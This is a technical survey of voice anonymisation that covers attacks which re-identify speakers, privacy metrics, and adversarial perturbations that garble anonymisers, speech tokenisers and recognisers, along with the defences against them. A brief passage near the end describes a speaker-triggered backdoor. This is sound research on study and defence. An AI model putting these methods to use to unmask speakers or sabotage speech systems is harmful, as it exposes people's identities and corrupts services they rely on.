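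Training the attacker's network works properly only if the anonymiser uses a new pseudo-speaker for every recording or the same one for everyone, as the 2024 rules required. If all of Anna's recordings come out in voice 17 and all of Ben's in voice 42, the network can distinguish them by learning those two voices, without finding any trace of the real Anna or Ben. It then fails on new people, which makes the anonymiser seem more protective than it is.

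### Rebuilt speech and transmitted vectors

Attacks on anonymisers are relevant to encoders that send vectors instead of sound, like the one Srivastava and colleagues studied in 2019, because many anonymisers rebuild sound from similar vectors. B5, for example, uses the quantised vectors and pitch of Champion and colleagues' design.

Let S be the speaker, Z the vectors, P the pitch and Y the rebuilt recording. If the synthesiser receives no other information that depends on the speaker, it can't add any, so

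I(Y;S) ≤ I(Z,P;S)

If an attacker can recognise people from the rebuilt recording, the vectors and the pitch together identify them. The attack doesn't show which of the two reveals their identity, and in experiments by Champion and colleagues, much of the identifying information came from the pitch.

When an attack on the rebuilt speech fails, the inequality does not imply that the vectors hide the speaker. The synthesiser may have discarded traces of the speaker that remain in the vectors, and someone who intercepts them could use those traces. A high EER on rebuilt speech is therefore weak reassurance for anyone who wants to transmit similar vectors, though a low EER is still a warning.

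### Losing the emotion with the voice

The 2024 competition asked teams to preserve the speaker's emotion as well as the words, and 13 teams submitted 36 systems. To measure emotion, the organisers used a classifier trained on ordinary speech to tell neutral, sad, angry and happy recordings apart. They took the share it recognised for each emotion and averaged the four shares, so guessing would score 25%. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) report these results, all with a semi-informed attacker:

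| Speech | EER | Word error rate | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Transcribed, then read out by a synthesiser (T8-1) | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |
| Random mix of T8-1 and voice conversion (T8-5) | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Neural codec (T10-2) | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Vectors blended from other speakers (T9) | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

T8-1 hid the speaker almost perfectly from the 2024 attacker, but a transcript carries little of the speaker's tone, and the classifier recognised almost none of the sad recordings.

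T10-2 seemed the best compromise. It uses a codec to separate the words, the pitch and the speaker's identity, then replaces the identity with a new vector:

new voice = 0.8 · average of real voices + 0.2 · random vector

The team had not anonymised the attacker's training data in the way the rules required, and the organisers warned that this could make the EER too high. Six systems reached an EER of 40%, but only four of them followed all the rules.

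For each recording, T8-5 chooses at random between the T8-1 method and a voice conversion method that replaces each WavLM vector with an average of similar vectors from another speaker. Used alone, that kind of conversion typically gave an EER of no more than 10%. A user whose recording gets the conversion is therefore probably much easier to recognise than the overall EER of 41.3% suggests.

### Stronger attackers

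The organisers then invited teams to attack seven of the anonymisers: three baselines and four submitted systems that had reached an EER of 40%. Of the 41 teams that registered, 11 submitted results. The best attackers reduced the EERs by 25% to 44% in relative terms.

One team had the best attacker against six of the seven systems. It started with a speaker verification network that others had already trained, and adapted it to the anonymised speech with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique leaves each existing weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

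adapted weights = W + B · A

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the attacker has to train only 8,192 numbers. The network can keep most of what it has already learned about voices while adapting to the anonymiser's distortions.

Another team won against T8-5. It trained a network on a mixture of datasets to extract a vector from each recording, then trained a separate statistical model on anonymised speech to compare the vectors. It also masked random blocks of time and frequency during training, a standard way to stop a network from relying on a few cues.

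Arefeen and colleagues have since built a stronger attacker. It processes each recording as mel-band energies and as WavLM vectors, in two parallel networks, and multiplies their outputs element by element. The WavLM side can then strengthen or weaken individual parts of the other output. They trained the attacker in three stages:

1. The network learns to recognise 5,944 people from more than a million ordinary recordings.
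2. It learns to recognise the original speakers in 2.6 million recordings, about 9,000 hours, that eight voice conversion programs have made to sound like other people.
3. It trains on speech processed by the anonymiser under attack.

The second stage works because voice conversion and voice anonymisation change speech in much the same way, so traces of a speaker that survive eight different converters are likely to survive an anonymiser too. None of the eight converters was among the seven systems under attack.

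The table shows the EERs that each attacker achieved on the same test recordings.

| Anonymiser | Standard attacker, 2024 | Best attacker in the challenge | Arefeen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3: phonetic transcription and synthesis | 27.3% | 20.5% | 15.7% |
| B4: neural codec | 30.3% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| B5: codebook and original pitch | 34.3% | 25.5% | 19.2% |
| T8-5: random mix of two methods | 41.3% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
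| T10-2: neural codec | 40.4% | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| T12-5: B5 with smoothed pitch | 42.8% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| T25-1: codebook and borrowed speaking style | 42.1% | 27.8% | 20.8% |

In the attacker challenge, the seven systems' EERs ended between 19.6% and 27.8%. Four stayed above 25%, and only B4 fell below 20%. The organisers' own accounts of these results disagree. In 2025, Tomashenko and colleagues wrote that the best anonymisers still had EERs above 25%. Their 2026 report on the anonymisation challenge gives at least 20% for all seven systems in one passage, but less than 20% in another for the four that had started above 40%. The second claim is wrong, because those four ended between 22.5% and 27.8%.

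The newer attacker needs little access to the anonymiser. With only a tenth of the training data in its third stage, it beat the best challenge attackers on every system except T8-5, where it was about level. Even without the third stage, its EERs of 18.1% on B4 and 27.3% on B5 were lower than those of the 2024 attacker that had trained on the two systems' output. So a company can't rely on keeping its anonymiser secret. The attacker in this test still had enrolment recordings that had gone through the anonymiser, so secrecy might help a little.

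T10-2 offered the best compromise in 2024, but its EER later fell to 7.0%, close to the 4.6% for undisguised speech. Arefeen and colleagues think this happened because some of the converted training speech came from methods similar to those in T10-2. Chandra and colleagues, who studied the same seven systems, suspect a flaw in the original test, because they believe the enrolment recordings for T10-2 had only been re-synthesised in the speaker's own voice. The 2024 attacker would then have been comparing natural voices with disguised ones, much as an ignorant attacker does, and that mismatch would have caused the high EER. Both may be partly right, and under either explanation T10-2 hides the speaker poorly.

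The stronger attackers also cast doubt on older results, because a modern attacker would probably recognise the speakers in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues more often than their x-vector system did in 2019.

### The 2026 competition

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) adopts an attacker of this type as its official one. It is trained on the same 9,000 hours of converted speech and then on the output of each anonymiser. The plan reports an EER of 14.33% for B4 and 21.28% for B5, compared with 30.26% and 34.34% with the 2024 attacker.

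But the test pairs also changed. In 2024 the attacker compared men only with men and women only with women, and the organisers averaged the two EERs. The 2026 test adds pairs of a man and a woman, which increases the number of different-speaker pairs from 20,653 to 40,807. A single EER is now calculated over all pairs. The new pairs should be easier to reject if the anonymiser leaves any trace of the speaker's sex, which would lower the EER, but using the same threshold for men and women could raise it.

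Arefeen and colleagues used the 2024 test pairs and got 13.81% for B4 and 19.22% for B5, both slightly lower than the 2026 figures. The drop therefore occurs even without the change of test pairs, and the stronger attacker probably accounts for nearly all of it.

B2, a baseline that shifts the resonances of the voice without using a neural network, gives almost no protection against the new attacker. The equal error rate (EER) is 4.71% for speech anonymised with B2, compared with 3.91% for original speech.

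### Rhythm, accent and words

Most anonymisers mainly replace timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. They often keep much of the way a person speaks, partly because users want to preserve emotion.

Two baselines for the multilingual part of the 2026 competition show how much this matters. Both use Whisper to transcribe the speech and a synthesiser to read the transcript in an artificial voice. BM2 also gives the synthesiser the length of each sound and altered versions of the speaker's pitch and loudness. In BM3, the synthesiser predicts all three from the text.

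| Language | EER, original speech | EER with the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing (BM2) | EER from the text alone (BM3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 7.5% | 16.6% | 46.5% |
| Spanish | 4.9% | 10.0% | 45.7% |
| German | 11.4% | 12.1% | 47.3% |
| English | 4.8% | 8.5% | 22.7% |

Keeping the pitch, loudness and timing removed most of the protection in every language, and almost all of it in German. Neither baseline is practical yet, because their average word error rates are 31% for BM2 and 22% for BM3.

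The low EER for BM3 in English is puzzling, since its synthesiser receives little more than the text. One possible explanation is that the words themselves help identify the speaker. The recordings come from audiobooks, so an attacker who hears the same character's name in two recordings can guess that the same person read both. One team in the attacker challenge trained its attacker on text alone, but broke the rules by using an undeclared language model. *VoxATtack* (2025) describes an attacker that combines text and sound.

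If an attack identifies a speaker by recognising the book they are reading, the anonymiser may still have hidden their voice. Results on audiobooks may therefore overstate the risk for other kinds of speech.

Timing is a more general problem. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025) built attackers that represent a speaker by how long each sound lasts in its context. Context matters because the same vowel may be longer before one consonant than before another.

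Small differences in timing become useful when an attacker has many sounds to measure. Suppose Anna's vowels last 10 milliseconds longer than Ben's on average, but the length of each person's vowels typically varies by 30 milliseconds. An attacker can learn almost nothing about who is speaking from one vowel. But the average of 100 independent vowels typically varies by only 30/√100 = 3 milliseconds, so the difference between Anna and Ben becomes easy to detect.

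An encoder that sends vectors at a fixed rate also reveals how long each sound lasts, even if a codebook has removed all timbre from the individual vectors. To hide the timing, the device would have to change the length of the sounds or send something closer to text.

Chandra and colleagues compared an ordinary speaker network with one trained on speech with altered timbre, so that it had to rely more on rhythm, speaking style and accent. They used versions of both that had also been trained on anonymised speech. For six of the seven anonymisers, the altered-timbre network ranked the correct speaker first more often than the ordinary one. The exception was T10-2, where the ordinary network already did very well.

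Accent is another clue to a speaker's identity, and *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) examines it. *VoxGuard* (2025) reports that simple attacks recovered both accent and gender almost perfectly from anonymised speech. Neither is enough to identify most people, but either can rule out many candidates.

### Who is at risk behind an average EER?

The same EER can describe different risks. Suppose an anonymiser leaves half of its users perfectly recognisable, while the attacker can only guess about the other half. With a threshold that splits the guesses evenly, the attacker is wrong on half of the pairs for the users it guesses about and on none for the rest, so the EER is 25%. An anonymiser that gives every user an EER of 25% has the same score, but it gives all of them some protection.

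Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, studied nearly 5,000 speakers and found that many were either easy or hard to link to their anonymised speech, with fewer in between. But the people at risk changed with the anonymiser, the attacker and the amount of speech, and no single factor explained who was at risk. A company therefore can't test its users once and warn those with distinctive voices, because a new attacker may recognise different people.

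Averages can also hide differences between groups. In the 2024 competition, one system based on a neural codec had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men. Another system, based on voice conversion, had an EER of 24% for women and 37% for men.

Chandra and colleagues use a measure called similarity rank disclosure, which treats the attack as a search through a list of suspects. The attacker ranks N known people by their similarity to a recording. If the correct person comes first in a share γ₁ of the searches, then a first place discloses

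log₂ N + log₂ γ₁ = log₂(N · γ₁) bits

about the speaker. With 40 people, guessing puts the correct person first 2.5% of the time, which gives log₂(40 × 0.025) = 0 bits. Perfect recognition gives log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits.

Chandra and colleagues measured EERs of about 41% for both T8-5 and T10-2, but the correct person came first in only 4.6% of searches for T8-5 (0.9 bits), compared with 69.4% for T10-2 (4.8 bits). The T10-2 figure may be too high for disguised speech because they pooled the enrolment and trial recordings. If the enrolment recordings were undisguised, some searches compared two undisguised recordings. Arefeen and colleagues avoided this problem by including a trial recording in every pair, and their 7.0% EER also shows that T10-2 protects people poorly.

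Local information disclosure, another measure from 2026, applies the same idea to single recordings. It converts the attacker's similarity scores into a probability for each candidate, then calculates how many bits the recording reveals about the true speaker. Even some systems with an EER of about 48% had recordings that revealed 1 bit, which doubles the attacker's chance of naming the right person.

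Attackers also don't have to use the threshold where the false-match and missed-match rates are equal, which is where the equal error rate (EER) is measured. Someone searching a large collection may accept missing some targets to keep false matches very low. *VoxGuard* reports that the EER substantially understates the leak in this situation. Other attackers can tolerate a long list of suspects. For the weakest system in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (2025), the correct person was among the 50 most similar candidates 45% of the time.

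An anonymiser that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. *Beyond EER* (2026) tests each system on more than 22,000 speech segments from three collections and finds that none is best on every measure.

Real attackers may also have information that isn't in the recording. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (2026) describes tests in which the attacker knows where candidates come from as well as how they sound. Suppose 4,949 people could have made a call and the attacker learns that the caller comes from a region where only 50 of them live. That reduces the uncertainty from 12.3 to 5.6 bits before the attacker analyses the voice. If the recording then reveals 1 bit, the probability of the true speaker rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. Without the location, the same bit would raise it only from 1 in 4,949 to about 1 in 2,475.

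## Do speaker-hiding representations withstand adversarial examples?

Hiding the speaker does little to protect a speech system from adversarial examples. It is meant to stop an attacker from identifying the speaker from the system's output, but an adversarial example changes the input so that the system passes on the wrong words. In October 2026, researchers reported that perturbations with about a fiftieth of the speech's amplitude ruined the output of two voice anonymisers. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on a recogniser with speaker-adversarial training. Any conclusion about those recognisers is therefore an inference, but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

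### Ignoring a voice and ignoring a perturbation

Speaker-adversarial training pushes an encoder E to produce similar vectors when different people say the same words. If Anna and Ben read the same sentence, the ideal result is

E(Anna's recording) ≈ E(Ben's recording)

Robustness is a condition on a single recording x and everything close to it:

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ is small for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

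The training compares recordings that people actually make. Robustness must also hold for sounds that no voice or room would produce, and a single failure violates it.

A linear example shows how an encoder can have one property without the other. Suppose a recording consists of two numbers. The first depends only on the voice, and the second is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". Anna's "yes" is (3, 0.2) and Ben's is (−3, 0.2). To hide the speaker, the encoder removes the part of x that lies along the speaker direction u = (1, 0):

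E(x) = x − (uᵀx)·u

Both recordings become (0, 0.2), so nobody can tell Anna from Ben. Now an attacker adds δ = (0, −0.3) to Anna's recording. Because the encoder is linear,

E(x + δ) = E(x) + E(δ) = (0, 0.2) + (0, −0.3) = (0, −0.1)

and the system hears "no". The perturbation passes through unchanged because it has no component along u. The encoder would have deleted a perturbation of (0.3, 0), but an attacker who wants to change the word has no reason to use one.

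If a recogniser had been relying on the voice, removing it can make the recogniser more or less robust, depending on the recording. Suppose a recogniser computes 0.6 × voice + 0.8 × word and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1 here. A recording with voice −0.5 and word 1 scores 0.5, so the attacker needs a perturbation of size 0.5. Without the voice, the score is 0.8 and the weight vector has length 0.8, so the required size doubles to 1.0. For a recording with voice 1 and word 0.5, removing the voice halves the required size from 1.0 to 0.5.

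A stable encoder doesn't necessarily hide the speaker. For example, if an encoder outputs only the average spectrum of a recording, a faint perturbation barely changes its output, but that average reveals a lot about whose voice it is.

A meaningful robustness test has to attack something the representation is supposed to preserve, usually the words. If a representation contained no speaker information, a classifier choosing among 251 people would already be guessing, with about 0.4% accuracy. An adversarial example could lower that to zero, but the drop would show little about robustness.

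### Two anonymisers that lost the words

Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*. They attacked the baseline anonymisers B4 and B5, which convert speech into a sequence of codebook entries and rebuild it in another voice. B5 gets its vectors from wav2vec 2.0. B4 uses an encoder based on HuBERT, and a second network combines the resulting entries with a recording of the new voice.

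The attacker wants as many frames as possible to end up with the wrong entry. With h for a frame's vector before the codebook and h′ for the same frame after the perturbation, the goal is

maximise the share of frames for which entry(h′) ≠ entry(h)

This share has no useful gradient, so Panariello and colleagues maximised the distance between the vectors instead:

maximise the average over all frames of ‖h − h′‖₁

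Distance is an imperfect substitute because a vector can move far without changing its codebook entry. If the codebook contains only (0, 0) and (4, 0), a vector at (4, 0) could move to (9, 0) and keep its entry. But the program also counts the changed entries, and it stops once 95% of the frames have a new entry or after 700 steps.

When B5 processes several recordings together, it adds silence to the end of the shorter ones. Early tests showed that this could weaken the perturbation, so the program added a random amount of silence, up to three seconds, at every step of the search.

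The researchers tried three limits on the size of the perturbation, and no limit. The limit seems to apply to the square root of the sum of the perturbation's squared samples over the whole recording, because a change of 0.3 in every sample would drown out the speech. The table shows the effect on the stronger benchmark attacker of 2026, which tries to recognise speakers, and on an ordinary speech recogniser that transcribes the altered recordings before they are anonymised.

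| Limit | Signal-to-noise ratio | EER, B4 | EER, B5 | Word error rate, B4 perturbation | Word error rate, B5 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 14.3% | 21.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 50 dB | 20.0% | 26.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 44 dB | 30.6% | 37.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 34 dB | 44.5% | 47.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Unlimited | 27 dB | 45.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% | 2.6% |

Panariello and colleagues present the perturbation as a defence. A semi-informed attacker runs known recordings of Anna through the anonymiser before comparing them with an anonymous call. If Anna perturbed her recordings before posting them online, the anonymiser turns them into largely unintelligible speech, and the comparison fails. The EER for B4 then rises from about 14% to 45%.

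The anonymised call is exactly the same as before, so B4 hides the caller no better than it did. An attacker who finds an old interview that Anna never altered can still use it. The EER rises because B4 fails to process the altered recordings properly.

That failure makes the experiment a test of robustness. Someone other than Anna could add the same kind of perturbation to speech that she wants to anonymise, and the service at the other end would then receive garbled words. At the 0.3 limit, the perturbation has about a fiftieth of the amplitude of the speech. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were probably several times as strong relative to the speech, but they had to produce a chosen sentence, which is harder.

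The evidence that the words were garbled is less complete than the evidence on EER. Panariello and colleagues judged the anonymised output by casual listening and reported no word error rate. They also didn't report what share of the frames changed at each limit. An EER near 50% is consistent with their description of the sound, but clear words in a distorted voice could also produce that EER.

### How audible was it, and did it spread?

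PESQ, an automatic score that estimates how listeners would rate a recording's quality, has a maximum of about 4.5. It stayed at 4.3 or higher for the two tighter limits, but fell to about 3.5 at a limit of 0.3 and 2.6 without a limit. Panariello and colleagues ran no formal listening test. They call the perturbations imperceptible based on the signal-to-noise ratio, but a PESQ score of 2.6 suggests a noticeable change.

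Even without a limit, the perturbations for B5 hardly affected the ordinary recogniser, which still got 97% of the words right. The unlimited perturbations for B4 made it get almost 30% of the words wrong, although it shares no components with B4. A different recogniser had an error rate of only 6.6% on the same recordings. If perturbations transferred because of similar design, those for B5 should have done more damage, since B5 and the first recogniser both build on wav2vec 2.0. The researchers could not explain the difference.

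### Can the attacker clean the recording?

An attacker who suspects that Anna has altered her recordings can try purification, processing them to remove any perturbation. Panariello and colleagues tested this on B4. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the EER to between 20% and 22% for every limit. AudioPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, had about the same effect. Neither method brought the EER back down to the original 14.3%, because both distort the speech themselves. At the tightest limit, where the EER was only 20% before purification, neither helped the attacker.

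DAP, a diffusion model whose training data included adversarial perturbations, brought the EER almost back to its original level for all three limits, but not when the perturbation was unlimited.

The test with random noise also helps to rule out a simpler explanation of the result. On an eight-second recording with 128,000 samples, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a total size of

0.01 × √128,000 ≈ 3.6

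which is about twelve times the 0.3 limit, assuming samples between −1 and 1. With that much noise on top of the perturbation, the EER was still about half of what the perturbation caused alone. B4 therefore tolerates random noise well and fails on much weaker noise of the right shape.

### How much does a wrong codebook entry matter?

Many speech language models also receive speech as codebook entries. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked the tokenisers that produce these entries. The tokenisers are meant to preserve meaning, not to hide the speaker's identity, but they resemble the front ends of B4 and B5.

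The attack turns the output of several encoders away from its normal direction at the same time. It works on S3Tokenizer, a widely used tokeniser, and on HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and MFCCs. A penalty keeps most of the perturbation below the masking level. At full strength, the attack changed 99.88% of the entries from S3Tokenizer, compared with 56.12% for random noise with the same energy.

The second figure shows that counting changed entries overstates the damage. The same random noise left a recogniser based on HuBERT with a word error rate of 9.8%, so an encoder's output can apparently change a lot under noise that does limited harm to transcription. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers (2026)* similarly reports that image attacks that failed to change a model's final answer still changed most of the entries. Two neighbouring entries may stand for nearly the same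 sound, in which case swapping them matters little.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues did far more than swap neighbours. It raised the error rate of the HuBERT recogniser to 193%. Error rates can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said. When the researchers shifted the same perturbation in time, so that it no longer lined up with the speech it was made for, the error rate was 13.9%. The shifted perturbation has the same loudness and nearly the same spectrum as the original, so it is an even better control than random noise.

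They also followed the perturbation through the layers of HuBERT. The cosine similarity between the normal and altered vectors fell from 0.88 at the input to 0.08 at the last layer. In Whisper it was still 0.85 at the last layer, yet the word error rate rose to 111%, so a modest change in the representation can evidently ruin a transcript.

Speakers often become harder to identify in deeper layers, so a designer concerned with privacy may prefer that a device send the output of a deep layer to the cloud. In HuBERT, however, the perturbation changed the last layer most. This is partly to be expected because the attack targeted the encoder's output, and an attacker might do just as much damage to an earlier layer by targeting it. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that a deep layer filters out small disturbances along with the speaker's voice.

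These perturbations, at signal-to-noise ratios of about 16 to 18 dB, are much louder than those that broke B4 and B5. They also worked on systems whose parameters the attacker had not used. On English speech from a single reader, three commercial recognisers had word error rates of 20% to 50%, compared with 2% to 4% on clean recordings and 4% to 7% with random noise.

### Noise as a defence

Other methods are designed specifically for robustness. The simplest is to add random noise to the recording before it reaches the recogniser, since even faint noise can destroy a fragile perturbation.

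An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, can account for the noise by using expectation over transformations, as Carlini and Wagner did.

Randomised smoothing turns added noise into a guarantee. The system classifies many noisy copies of a recording and outputs the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the right answer comes up with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with a total size below

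R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5. This holds for every attacker, including those who know the defence.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, calculated such guarantees for a classifier that recognises the ten spoken digits. With σ = 0.5 and a classifier trained on noisy speech, they could guarantee a correct answer for 39% of recordings against any perturbation of size up to 0.25, and for 14% against any of size up to 1. Adding noise this strong makes even unattacked recordings hard to recognise, and the classifier got only 49% of them right. A whole sentence has far more than ten possible transcripts, so a clear majority is much harder to reach.

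### Compression, and a misleading gradient

Compression throws away details that listeners don't need, and may throw away the perturbation too. A neural codec compresses speech using several codebooks in a row. The first replaces each vector with its nearest entry, the next does the same to the remaining difference, and so on. Using fewer codebooks removes more detail from both the speech and the perturbation.

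Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested whether compression protects a small version of Whisper. Their basic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual multi-step version of the gradient-sign attack. PGD raised the word error rate from 5.3% to 38.5% while changing no sample by more than a thousandth of the recording's peak. Compressing the altered recording before transcription lowered the rate to 19.6% with MP3, 19.2% with Opus and 8.9% with Mimi, a neural codec. For a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus caused more errors than the attack itself had.

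The attacker in those tests ignored the codec. An attacker who accounts for it needs a gradient through the codebooks, and usually substitutes the straight-through estimator that Carlini and Wagner used for MP3. The codecs looked excellent against this attack. With a limit five times as high, Whisper's error rate was only about 7% behind each of three neural codecs, compared with 77% for PGD without any defence.

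That result is suspicious because an attacker who knew about the codec and had a larger budget did less damage than one who knew nothing about it. Prescott and colleagues found that the attacker's search had made little progress, because the substitute gradient contains no information about which codebook entry a small change would select.

They then replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average during the search. For a vector r and codebook entries e₁, e₂ and so on,

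weight of entry i = exp(−‖r − eᵢ‖² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ)

Suppose two entries are at squared distances of 1 and 2. With τ = 1, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so moving r slightly changes the average and the attacker has a gradient to follow. With τ = 0.1, the nearer entry gets a weight above 0.9999, so the result is almost the same as the real codec's. The program gradually lowers τ from 1 to 0.1 and tests the finished recording on the unmodified codec.

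This attack caused far more errors than the straight-through version and largely removed the apparent advantage of using a moderate number of codebooks. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune the schedule for τ to each codec, so an attacker who did could probably cause even more errors.

The finding applies directly to speaker-hiding encoders with a codebook, because the codebook could make an encoder look robust to an attack that uses a poor gradient. Panariello and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the vectors just before the codebook, where an ordinary gradient is available.

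### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into natural speech through many small denoising steps. AudioPure, the system introduced by Wu and colleagues, uses only the last few of them. It first mixes the suspicious recording x with random noise z:

noisy recording = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here a is slightly below 1, so most of the speech survives while the noise covers the perturbation. The model then removes the noise step by step. Since it has learned only what natural speech sounds like, it should restore the speech without the perturbation. The recogniser needs no further training.

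Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on spoken digits. They gave the attacker full knowledge of AudioPure, computed exact gradients through the denoising steps, and limited the change in any sample to 0.002.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% |
| Smoothing or filtering | 99% to 100% | 1% |
| Robustness training | 100% | 71% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% |

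Random noise makes gradients unreliable, but averaging them over several runs hardly helped the attacker. Louder perturbations require more noise to cover them, which also removes more of the speech. When the perturbation limit was eight times as high, a shorter version of the attack reduced accuracy to 53% with the standard three denoising steps. Five steps raised it to 69%, but ten gave only 63%.

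These are the best results here for any defence under an adaptive attack, but each recording contains a single word from a list of ten. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection (2026)* mentions a later system, WavePurifier, that extends the method to longer speech.

AudioPure helps less on full sentences. It was the best of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried against their own attack, reducing one recogniser's word error rate from 104% to 21.6%. Two programs that remove background noise reduced it to about 38% and 43%. Even with AudioPure, the error rate was still far above the 1.4% on clean speech. The attacker had not adapted to AudioPure or any of the other defences, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as a test of adaptive defences. An attacker who did adapt would presumably cause more errors.

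### Training on perturbations

Robustness training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack on the current model. The 71% accuracy on spoken digits shows that it can protect a model against an attacker who knows everything about it, but that attacker's changes to the audio were limited in the same way as those in training. When the limit was on the changes' total energy instead, accuracy fell to 65%, while AudioPure's stayed at 84%.

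Liao and colleagues compared robustness training with other defences on Whisper-small. The table gives word error rates on English audiobooks. VMI-FGSM is a variant of the gradient-sign attack designed to transfer better between models. The last column shows results for Liao and colleagues' own attack, which shifts WavLM's vectors and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Shifted WavLM vectors |
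|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Robustness training (four versions) | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |

If PGD were the only attack, robustness training would almost solve the problem, while adding about one error per hundred words. It also works against the short sound that silences Whisper, reducing the error rate from 99.5% to about 6%. But the attack through WavLM remains almost as strong. Robustness training and AudioPure are both designed to counter small added noise, whereas the vocoder produces a completely new recording that sounds like natural speech.

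Ten listeners couldn't tell 86% of the rebuilt recordings from the originals, and they got only 5.5% of the words wrong when they typed out what they heard. The attack also worked when a loudspeaker played 100 of the altered sentences to smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for clean recordings played the same way.

Even these figures may overstate the defences' strength. Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the original Whisper-small rather than on the defended versions they tested, so the 8% to 10% under PGD measures resistance to attacks transferred from a closely related model. The defences also have side effects. AudioPure raised the character error rate on clean Mandarin speech from 6% to 28%.

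Zhang and colleagues applied robustness training to the tokeniser itself, which is closer to what a speaker-hiding encoder would need. They trained their tokeniser, ROSETok, to reconstruct clean recordings from noisy ones and to produce vectors that match those Whisper computes from the clean recordings. They first used about 97,000 hours of speech with random noise, then 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack.

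In the test, a small language model identified spoken commands from each tokeniser's vectors. StableToken, an earlier tokeniser designed to resist noise, scored 96.7 out of 100 on clean speech, 95.4 with random noise and 35.0 under attack. ROSETok scored 62.4 under attack before the extra training and 77.9 after it, compared with about 93 on clean speech. StableToken's results also show that testing with random noise alone can miss a weakness to attack.

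The 77.9 comes from a test whose perturbations were made with the same attack as those in the extra training. That attack used other encoders and never targeted ROSETok. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, defences that rely on retraining tend to work best on attacks included in the retraining. An attack that turned ROSETok's own vectors away from their normal direction would be a much harder test.

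Combining defenses may help. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition (2022)* reports that adding FeCo, a transformation of the computed features, to models with robustness training made them harder to attack, even for adaptive attackers.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a test of adversarial examples on a recogniser with speaker-adversarial training. In *A Tandem Framework Balancing Privacy and Security for Voice User Interfaces*, Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2021) complained that researchers study voice privacy and voice security separately, and that nobody knows what a weakness in one means for the other. They studied a different kind of attack, and found that software for detecting fake voices tends to flag anonymised speech.

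Voice conversion programs also separate the words from the speaker, and they have faced adversarial examples since 2020. That year, in *Defending Your Voice*, Huang, Lin and colleagues added noise to a person's recordings so that such a program could no longer imitate the voice. The attack disrupts the speaker's part of the representation and doesn't show whether the part with the words is any more stable.

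Removing speaker information can block an attack that depends on it, but this protection can fail. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when one particular person speaks. They found that anonymisation stopped protecting against the backdoor once the attacker included anonymised recordings in the model's training.

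Speaker hiding could also plausibly help against some adversarial examples. The attack by Liao and colleagues makes changes that resemble natural speech, and some of them may resemble a change of voice. An encoder that has learned to ignore differences between voices might ignore those changes. But the attacker could search for changes that the encoder doesn't ignore. Such changes must exist because the encoder has to distinguish words to be useful, though robustness training could force the attacker to make larger ones.

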